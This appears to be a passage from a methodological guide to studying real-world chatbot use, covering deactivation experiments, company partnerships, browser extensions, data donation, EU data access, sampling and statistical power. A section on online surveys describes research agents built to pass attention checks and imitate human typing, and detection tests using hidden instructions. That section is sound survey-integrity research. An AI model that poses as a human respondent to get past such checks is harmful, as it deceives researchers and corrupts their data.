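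About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track which apps they used. All of the time they would have spent on Instagram went to other apps, and so did about three-quarters of the Facebook time. The participants in 2018 had reported a much larger shift to offline activities, but nobody had tracked their phones. In any deactivation study, the treatment includes what people do instead. Someone who gives up ChatGPT might ask a colleague, search the web or leave the task undone, and each could affect them differently.

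### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can use a small diary study to learn what people do without AI. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 frequent users of language models in South Korea went without them for four working days. Whenever they felt the urge to use a model, they could fill in a web diary, and they wrote 200 entries. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not estimate an effect, but a study like this is a cheap way to decide which outcomes a larger experiment should measure.

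The larger experiment came a few months later. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They had screened 7,900 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to stop for $40 a week. The 14-day group could earn $80 for staying away, while the one-day group got $5.71.

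A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also read the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, so it could detect people who had switched to using ChatGPT on their phones. It could not detect the use of other assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had fully complied.

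Giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. Participants also reported seeing 0.18 standard deviations more people in person and having slightly more social support. In short daily questionnaires, the gap in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks. Working time, emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably.

This is surprising, because most of these people did not use ChatGPT for company. For 84% of them, productivity was the most common purpose, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In the final survey, 7.7% of the 14-day group's comments mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Another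 9.2% described having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. People who were socializing more after one week also tended to be less lonely at the end. But the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to socialize, so other differences between people could explain that pattern.

Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This is larger than the effect during the break, but the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. People in the 14-day group also said they were using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared did not show a significant difference in use.

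The result on loneliness deserves some caution. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, and studies that only just detect a small effect tend to overestimate it. They also changed their preregistered main analysis, although they report that an analysis close to the original plan gave a similar estimate. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and people who stay away for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the 14-day group. But some of those assigned to 14 days kept using AI, which should have made the measured effect smaller than that of stopping completely.

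The lack of an effect on emotional state is even less conclusive. It took almost 20,000 Facebook users to reliably measure an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations. A study of 625 people could easily miss an effect of that size, so the result does not show that ChatGPT is better or worse for people's mood than Facebook.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not fall more among those who used it for more minutes a day. This fits the idea that established use has effects that a study of beginners would miss. But people who joined ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways, so this is not proof.

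### Who refuses the payment

The results of all three experiments cover only people who agreed to stop. In the 2018 experiment, 39% of participants wanted more than the $102 on offer. In 2020, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% ended up in the experiment, mostly because few people click on such invitations.

A survey gives some idea of who would refuse to give up AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that half of users would accept about $11. The average price was at least $124.50, because a minority wanted far more and 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Frequent users wanted the most, with a median about $37 higher than that of people who rarely used AI.

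Nobody had to stop using AI and nobody was paid, so the exact sums are doubtful. But they suggest that $40 a week would be enough to get most users to stop, though not some of those who depend on AI most. Stopping might change these people's lives more than other people's, or in a different way. A student who uses ChatGPT for recipes may call her mother instead, while a freelancer who has taken on twice as much work because of it may spend the two weeks working late.

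Raising the payment would bring in more of these people, but the price is rising. The median in the same survey had been only about $3.40 in July 2025. A very large payment may itself affect people, and in a design with a short-break control group, the two groups already receive different amounts of money.

### If everyone stopped at once

Someone who gives up AI on her own still lives among people who use it. She can ask a colleague for help, and the colleague may ask ChatGPT. Her employer still sets deadlines as if everyone uses AI. If the whole office stopped, colleagues might have less time to help her, or they might need her help and talk to her more. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could therefore be higher or lower than AI's effect on loneliness across society.

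Allcott and colleagues give the same warning about Facebook, where a user's experience depends on whether their friends are there. They compare their result with a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook opened to different colleges at different times, so Braghieri and colleagues could compare whole campuses with and without it. They found that it worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, somewhat more than the 0.060 that individuals gained by leaving in 2020. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the group matters, since the early Facebook had no news feed and its users were all students. But by phasing in access by campus, school or office, researchers can measure effects that people have on one another, which they would miss if they paid scattered individuals to stop.

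### When developers would not work without AI

Refusals can also ruin an experimental design that has worked before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced software developers about 19% slower. In August 2025, it began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

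By then, many developers were used to AI agents that could write and test code on their own. More of the developers METR approached declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

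Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. Across all ten, AI would save 24% of her time. If she keeps the last two out of the experiment, the researchers will find a saving of 10%, however carefully they randomize the rest.

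In the data METR collected, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. It also believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. The data had other problems besides missing developers and tasks. Some participants didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

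*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), supports METR's interpretation. AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If developers can tell in advance where AI will help most, it would probably have saved them a lot of time on the tasks they withheld.

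METR decided in February 2026 to change the design and described several alternatives. More developers might agree to work without AI if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would prevent them from withholding tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR also planned to rely more on questionnaires, records of how developers use AI, and tests of what agents can do alone.

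Researchers could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then gain nothing by holding back particular tasks. But a developer who dislikes doing half her work without AI is even less likely to join a study that might require her to do all of it that way. The estimate would also be less precise, because researchers could no longer compare the same person's tasks with and without AI.

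## Getting access to real use

Researchers who have chosen a comparison still need a way to reach people's everyday conversations with AI. Companies hold most of the records and control the systems people use. There are five main routes around or through this problem:

| Route | What researchers can change | What they can see | Main cost | Who can stop the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with the company | Whatever the company allows | Whatever the company shares, often for huge numbers of users | Years of negotiation and review | The company |
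| Purpose-built assistant | Nearly everything | All chats with that assistant, none with others | Software, model fees and payments to participants | The supplier of the model, if it runs on the supplier's servers |
| Browser extension | What appears on the page | What participants do in that browser | Software that may need repairs when the site changes | The company, by blocking the extension or changing its site |
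| Data donation | Nothing | Past chats of people who agree to share them | Recruiting people and helping them export their data | The company, by limiting exports |
| Public or company-published logs | Nothing | Full chats if public, usually only totals if company-published | Little | The company, by not publishing |

Researchers can run an experiment only through a partnership, a purpose-built assistant or an extension. Donated chats can still be useful within an experiment, as they were in the two-week AI deactivation study.

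### Working with the company

The best-documented partnership is the study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which included the six-week deactivation experiment. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project for three years and sat in on about 350 online meetings. He described how it worked in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

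The outside academics controlled the research design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They never had users' raw data on their own computers, though they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

Meta could refuse anything that might endanger users' privacy or break a legal agreement. It also refused to let the academics invent features. The academics could pay people to leave Facebook or show them posts in chronological order, but they could not design and test a feed meant to reduce polarization.

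Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

Wagner is concerned about how a company can influence which questions get answered, and when. He does not accuse Meta of changing any results. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He could not tell whether this case was concealment or a misunderstanding.

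Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the studies least likely to show large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyze, which is an innocent reason for the order. But when the first four papers came out, almost three years after the election, Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented them as evidence that there was little reason to blame the company's platforms for polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

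AI companies often study their users with even less outside control. OpenAI employees wrote most of *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), and Anthropic's staff analyze conversations with Claude. Some studies are collaborations, such as a four-week trial of chatbot use and loneliness that OpenAI ran with MIT researchers. An in-house team has better data and knows the system better than any outsider, but it usually depends on the company for funding and permission to publish, two of Wagner's concerns. Readers can therefore put some trust in its published numbers, but they should not conclude that a harm is rare just because the company has published nothing about it.

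A partnership with an AI company may also be harder to arrange than the one with Meta. Wagner found Meta especially reluctant to let researchers study what people wrote in their posts. Chatbot research is often mainly about what people write, and much of that is more private than a Facebook post. Before designing a study, academics should get a written right to publish and a list of the grounds on which the company can refuse a request. They should also ask who will hold the raw data.

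### Building an assistant or altering an existing one

Researchers who build their own assistant, as Velez and colleagues did, can choose its instructions and record every conversation. They also have to keep it working for months. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists fixing bugs, recruiting people and keeping them in the study among the main obstacles. If the assistant is worse than ChatGPT, participants will use it for the paid tasks and take their real problems elsewhere, where the researchers can't see them. If the assistant runs on a model with downloadable weights, nobody can update or withdraw the model halfway through the study.

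A browser extension lets people keep the service they already use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one to reorder posts on X without the company's cooperation. *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

Whenever a participant opened their feed, the extension intercepted it and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight kinds of content, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. If a post contained at least four of the eight, the software counted it as polarizing. It then sent back a reordered feed. This took about three seconds when the feed first opened, so the researchers added the same delay for the control groups.

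Two experiments ran in parallel. In one, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed. In the other, it added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds because the researchers couldn't access all of X's posts. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. The treatment lasted seven days, after three days of normal use.

People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, but the evidence is stronger because the two experiments shifted feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the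 extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The researchers tested a feed that no company had built, a kind of experiment that Meta had ruled out. The Meta partnership's experiments had found no detectable effect of a chronological feed on polarization. A chronological feed changes many things at once, while the extension changed only the posts that the researchers suspected of increasing polarization.

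This approach led to a smaller and more unusual sample. Of 5,626 people who began the screening, 1,256 finished the study. Many dropped out at the start because they were on a phone or an unsupported browser. The researchers also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, and asked everyone to use X only through the website. They measured the main outcome one day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the payments of $20 to each person who finished came to only about $25,000, which many university teams could afford.

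Allen and Tucker, in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, place this design between lab studies and rare collaborations with platforms. Tucker also has experience with platform collaborations, since he co-led the academic team in the Meta study.

Researchers could do something similar with chatbots, for example by having an extension rewrite each answer to be less flattering before the user sees it. But the company's server would still hold the original answer, so the chatbot's next reply might refer to praise the user never read. The extension could instead add an instruction to each message the user sends, although the user might later find the instruction in their chat history. Neither method would reach people who use the chatbot's phone app.

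### Summarizing chats that nobody reads

Company logs cover far more people than any of these experiments, but the company can't simply let analysts read private conversations. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a system called Clio, which uses AI models to do the reading:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and summarizes what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
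2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations, because even a general description of a rare case could identify someone.
5. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

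An analyst might learn that 3% of conversations were about fixing websites, without seeing any of those conversations. Because the clusters come from the data, Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues chose categories for users' messages in advance. Software first removed personal information from the messages, and then models sorted them by topic and by whether they concerned work. The researchers saw the categories but not the messages. Because the categories were fixed, they could compare one month with another, and they found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.

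Both methods depend on the models reading correctly, and small errors matter a great deal when a topic is rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 chats are about suicide. A classifier finds 90% of them, or 450, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500, or 995. It reports 1,445 chats, almost three times the true number, and most of the chats it flagged are about something else. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

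true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5%, which is correct. But someone has to read some of the chats to measure the error rates. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human readers on messages from WildChat, a public collection.

WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT on a public website in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million. Like other public collections from those years, it is now mostly a record of older models. It is also missing many kinds of users, since people who already had a ChatGPT account didn't need the site and people with something private to discuss had good reason to avoid it. It has no chats from phone apps or with assistants that remember earlier conversations. An error rate measured on these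 chats may therefore be wrong for the conversations that matter most.

Even perfect logs, like other observational data, would describe use without showing its effects. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make this point about studies of chatbot logs, while praising them for capturing natural behavior across many topics and kinds of people. For example, long-term users may write about loneliness more often than new users simply because less lonely users have left. Logs also don't show what happened after the chat. A user who asks whether to see a doctor rarely comes back to report whether she went.

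### Asking users for their own records

Data donation gives outside researchers access to conversations without the company's help. A ChatGPT user can request a copy of their data in the settings and download it through a link. Under a procedure that Boeschoten and colleagues set out in 2022 for social media and similar records, the participant then opens the file on their own device with the researchers' software. The software extracts only what the study needs, such as the date, length and topic of each chat. The participant reviews the extracted data and decides whether to send it, and the rest of the file stays on the device.

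Simple filtering software on the participant's device can count messages or search for words, but it may not recognize that a question about "my friend's drinking" is really about the user. A large language model would do better, but it usually runs on someone else's server, so using it would mean sending out the chats that filtering on the device is meant to keep private.

The great advantage of donation is that the records go back to before the study began. Researchers can see how people used a chatbot a year earlier without relying on participants' memory. The records also include chats from the phone app, which a browser extension misses. They don't include chats that the user deleted or had in another account.

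Many people refuse, even when they have already agreed to a demanding study. In the AI deactivation study, only about half of the participants shared their ChatGPT records. Suppose 20% of users discuss their health with a chatbot, and 30% of them agree to donate, compared with 60% of everyone else. Health users would then make up only 11% of donors:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.11

Weighting the donors to match the population by age and sex would not fix this bias, because people refuse based on what is in their chats. Researchers can gauge the bias by surveying everyone about their use before requesting the file, then comparing those who donate with those who don't. They can also ask for less data, since someone who would never hand over a conversation about an illness may be willing to share how many minutes they chatted each day.

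### Getting data by law

Researchers may soon have a legal way to get some of OpenAI's data. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must share data for research on risks to society. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in this group, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

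It's unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The Commission classified it as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ordinary chats don't necessarily involve a web search. They think chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but nobody has settled this. The obligations apply from January 2027.

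The law distinguishes between public and private data, and lets researchers at universities and nonprofits ask a company directly for anything publicly accessible on its service. This is useful for studying X, but conversations with ChatGPT are normally private. Even for social media, disputes are likely over what "publicly accessible" means (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

To get private data, researchers must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that they apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company is established has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or tell the researchers why it won't, though it can extend the deadline. The company can ask for changes to the request, but commercial secrecy is not an automatic ground for refusal.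 Instead, the regulator can impose stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyze the data in a secure environment without taking a copy.

So far this has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that they had not approved any, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. The regulator rejected the application in February on five of seven criteria, among them proof that the applicants qualified as researchers. Two of them had even taken part in a pilot of the process, according to the DSA Observatory's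 *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has also requested data on the AI summaries in Google's search results, which it describes in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

The Commission has been firmer about public data. It fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision also established that platforms can't use their terms of service to stop qualified researchers from automatically collecting public data. But the decision doesn't give researchers the right to alter what users see, so it offers little protection for an experiment like the one on X.

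A researcher planning a study for 2027 should therefore not rely on getting ChatGPT data this way. If regulators start approving requests, the most valuable data might come from experiments that companies have already run. Platforms constantly test new features on randomly chosen users, and Bruns notes that researchers have asked for access to those tests. With that data, outsiders could estimate how a feature affected users without running the experiment themselves.

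## Recruiting a sample that can answer the question

The target population is everyone the researchers want to draw a conclusion about, such as all American adults who use chatbots. Researchers can rarely reach all of them, so they work from a list of people they can contact, called the sampling frame. Only some of these people agree to take part, and some of those drop out before the end. The people who remain can differ greatly from the target population.

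### From 4.97 million invitations to 2,566 answers

The eight-week persuasion experiment shows this unusually clearly because Velez and colleagues recruited from state voter files, which list every registered voter with details such as age, party and which elections the person voted in. They could therefore compare their participants with the millions of people who never replied.

The researchers sampled from registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had a usable email address on file. This left out most people, since only about a quarter of Florida's voters had an email address on file. The researchers also skipped nearly all Yahoo addresses because they doubted their messages would get through.

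| Stage | People | Republicans | Voted in 2022 | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the voter files | About 37 million | 31.3% | 48.2% | 29.0% |
| Email address on file | 13.1 million | 28.0% | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Invited | 4.97 million | 26.3% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| Started the first survey | 7,099 | 18.1% | 54.8% | 19.6% |
| Randomly assigned | 3,160 | 16.4% | 61.0% | 20.3% |
| Answered the final survey | 2,566 | 16.7% | 62.5% | 21.6% |

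About one in 700 people who got an invitation started the survey. The share of Republicans fell from 31% of the voter files to 17% of the final sample, and more than half of that drop happened when people decided whether to reply. Democrats were about 65% more likely than Republicans to start. The voter files can't show why. Republicans may distrust university researchers, AI or both, and each possibility would affect a study of AI persuasion differently.

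The share who had voted in 2022 rose from 48% to 63%. Part of that rise came later, when the researchers kept only the 3,196 of 4,423 enrolled people who had been active during the four introductory weeks. People who vote in midterm elections are probably also more likely to fill in weekly surveys. In Florida, the only one of the three states whose file records race, the share of Black voters halved from 12.4% to 6.2%.

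Waiting four weeks before assigning people to conditions was still a good decision. Unreliable participants left before they could unbalance the groups, and 81% of each group then answered the final survey. But the results describe only people who keep up with a study for months.

### What weighting can repair

Researchers can correct some of these imbalances by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. To restore the Republican share in the final sample, they would give each Republican a weight of 31.3 / 16.7, or 1.87, and everyone else a weight of 68.7 / 83.3, or 0.82. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends more heavily on a few people. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it falls from 2,566 to about 2,200.

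In an experiment, the unweighted estimate is valid for the people who took part. Weighting changes it only if the treatment affects some kinds of people more than others. For example, the single open conversation about basic income moved people who already supported the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and people who opposed it by only 0.22. Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, and Velez and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.36. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the average would be 0.32.

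This correction assumes that the opponents who took part respond like those who didn't. Suppose a chatbot moves the Republicans in a study by 6 points but would move those who ignored the invitation by only 2. If nearly all Republicans ignored it, their true average is close to 2, and giving the participating Republicans more weight only increases the influence of the 6-point effect on the overall estimate.

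Researchers can weight only on traits they know for both the sample and the population. Voter files contain age and party, but not trust in AI or hours spent with a chatbot. A national survey can supply figures on AI use, so it's worth copying its questions word for word into the first questionnaire. Weighting can't add people who had no chance of taking part, such as those without an email address on file.

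### Where to find participants

| Source | Whom researchers can reach | What they know about people who decline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter file | Registered voters with contact details | Age, turnout and often party | Very few reply |
| Probability panel | People whom a survey organization chose at random and recruited | Their answers to earlier surveys | Expensive, with few members from any rare group |
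| Crowd-work site | People who do small online tasks for money | What the site records about its workers | Some careless, false or AI-written answers |
| Workplace | Staff of organizations that agree | Staff records, if the employer shares them | Unusual employers, and staff who may fear giving honest answers |
| School | Pupils of schools that agree | School records, if the school shares them | Few schools, each with its own teachers and habits |

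A probability panel is the best starting point for conclusions about a whole country. It also keeps out most fraud, because people can't sign themselves up. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analyzed an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans, in which 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% claimed at least one of four similarly implausible things. These respondents were especially likely to say they were young or Hispanic, which was probably often untrue. If a sample has too few young people, giving more weight to those who say they are young can magnify the false answers.

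Mercer also tested whether researchers can clean up such a sample by matching it to a voter file, and found that matching made the sample worse. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and most of those who refused were genuine. The share who had answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions was 7% among all respondents and 12% among those matched to a voter. Removing everyone who failed one of the implausible questions cut the share to 1%. So a voter file is a good list to recruit from, but matching to it is a poor way to screen people who have already volunteered.

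Crowd-work sites are cheap and fast, and for some questions they are also the setting being studied. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) points out that people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) are workers with clients, so an experiment on AI managers there takes place at work. The study compared AI and human management among 504 of these workers and found no significant difference in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment. But MTurk workers have no long-term contract and never meet their boss, so the result may not apply to warehouse workers.

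Dong and colleagues see two problems with studying staff whom AI already manages in ordinary companies. The companies that adopted AI management first are not typical, and workers who feel insecure may praise the system because they think their employer is watching. Researchers can reduce the second problem by collecting the answers themselves and promising workers in writing that managers will not see them.

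Many AI studies recruit whoever is available. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, the median had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000. Most recruited through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches. One expert warned that complete beginners may gain little from AI because they don't know how to use it, and might do much better six months later. Researchers should therefore measure participants' experience with AI before the study, and recruit people whose skill matches that of the users they want to describe.

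### People whom most samples miss

Most of the large experiments on AI use come from rich English-speaking countries. Velez and colleagues recruited Americans, as did the two-week AI deactivation study, and the largest experiments on persuasion recruited British adults. Their results may not hold elsewhere, because the effect of a chatbot depends on what people would do without it. In London, a medical chatbot may replace a call to a doctor, but where there are no doctors it may replace nothing. Models may also give worse answers in some languages. Weighting can't correct for these differences if the sample includes nobody from the countries in question, so researchers have to repeat the study there.

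Heavy and vulnerable users are also easy to miss, even though concerns about AI often center on them. People who depend on AI are the least willing to give it up for a study, and ethics boards may ask researchers to exclude people in distress. Those who remain are too few to analyze separately. If 1% of users rely on a chatbot for most of their emotional support, a study of 3,000 users will include about 30 of them, or 15 in each of two groups. If the chatbot harmed these people by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be only 0.01 standard deviations, which would hide the harm.

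Researchers who want to study a rare group have to look for its members, usually with a short screening questionnaire like the one in the AI deactivation study. To find 350 people from a group that makes up 1% of users, they would have to screen at least 35,000 users, even if everyone who qualified agreed to take part. Recruiting through clinics or support groups is cheaper, but it misses people who have never asked for help.

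### Answers written by AI

A newer problem with online samples is that AI may write some of the answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys on its own. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with instructions of about 500 words. For each survey, it received an invented age, income and education, and it kept a record of its answers to stay consistent. It also imitated human mouse movements and typing errors.

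The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. In one question, humans were instructed to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It could also guess what the researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, and should reconsider relying on online samples that are easy to join.

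Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that it is much easier for a program to complete one survey than to stay on a recruitment platform undetected. It would need an account with a believable history and would have to pass identity and device checks. They also think that Westwood fails to distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help from programs that take surveys on their own. One of these critics works for the recruitment platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is useful because the two problems need different evidence.

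For programs that work alone, the best evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because many humans failed them. Five worked well, including one that checked for unnatural typing and others that hid instructions in transparent text, which only a machine would read.

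Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 19.6% on a panel from the survey company Qualtrics and 41.0% on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. These rates are rough because each platform's sample had about 200 people or fewer, and some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in text, but the choice of platform clearly matters a lot.

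Outside experts also built agents to beat the tests. Those who didn't know what the tests were failed every time. One expert who knew them built an agent that escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The cost protects researchers only as long as it exceeds what surveys pay.

False answers can also come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which suspected bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and were filling in surveys for money.

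Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on participants who ask a chatbot for help, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They combined the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed. If a worker had used ChatGPT during a study, a model judged whether ChatGPT's output had contributed to an answer. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

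Of the 408 workers, 21 (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40%. But 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed other Prolific workers and asked 504 of them directly, only 11% admitted ever using AI this way. All 408 workers were regular ChatGPT users, but so were about 63% of the people in the survey, so many of those asked had probably forgotten or did not want to say.

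The 1% could be too high, because regular ChatGPT users probably get more help from it than other workers do, or too low, because three-quarters of the 408 also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see. The bigger uncertainty is who donated. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, only 767 completed it and shared their chats, and anyone who routinely passes surveys to ChatGPT had a good reason not to share them.

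An average across all studies also hides large differences between kinds of study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though copying a question doesn't prove that someone put it into a chatbot.

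If AI-written answers don't react to the treatment, they shrink the measured effect in proportion:

measured effect = (1 − share written by AI) × true effect

If AI writes 10% of answers, a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations appears as 0.36. At 1%, it appears as 0.396, which is a negligible difference.

Participants in studies of AI use are probably more likely than those in the average study to answer questions with AI. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance among heavier ChatGPT users, in longer studies and in better-paid ones, and a field study of AI often combines all three. A deactivation study has an additional problem because only the control group can ask ChatGPT to answer the questionnaire. AI-written answers would be concentrated in that group, which could create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one.

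Researchers can't rely on the platform alone to check for AI use, because Prolific's detector covers only open questions and about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. In all 60 cases where the instructions had banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay, they paid. In a field study, researchers who receive weekly answers from the same person can spot repeated signs of AI use that they would miss in a single survey.

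### How many people a study needs

The number of participants a study needs depends mostly on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. If researchers split N people into two equal groups and measure the outcome in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2/√N. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone shifts the result.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For that, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × 2/√N and solving for N gives:

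N = 4 × (2.8 / d)²

| Effect in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | About 350 |
| 0.10 | About 3,100 |
| 0.034 | About 27,000 |

The number of people a study needs grows with the square of the precision it requires, so detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many people. A study of 110 people, the median among those that Paskov and colleagues discussed, can reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.53 standard deviations. If a study of that size finds no significant effect, a moderate one may still exist.

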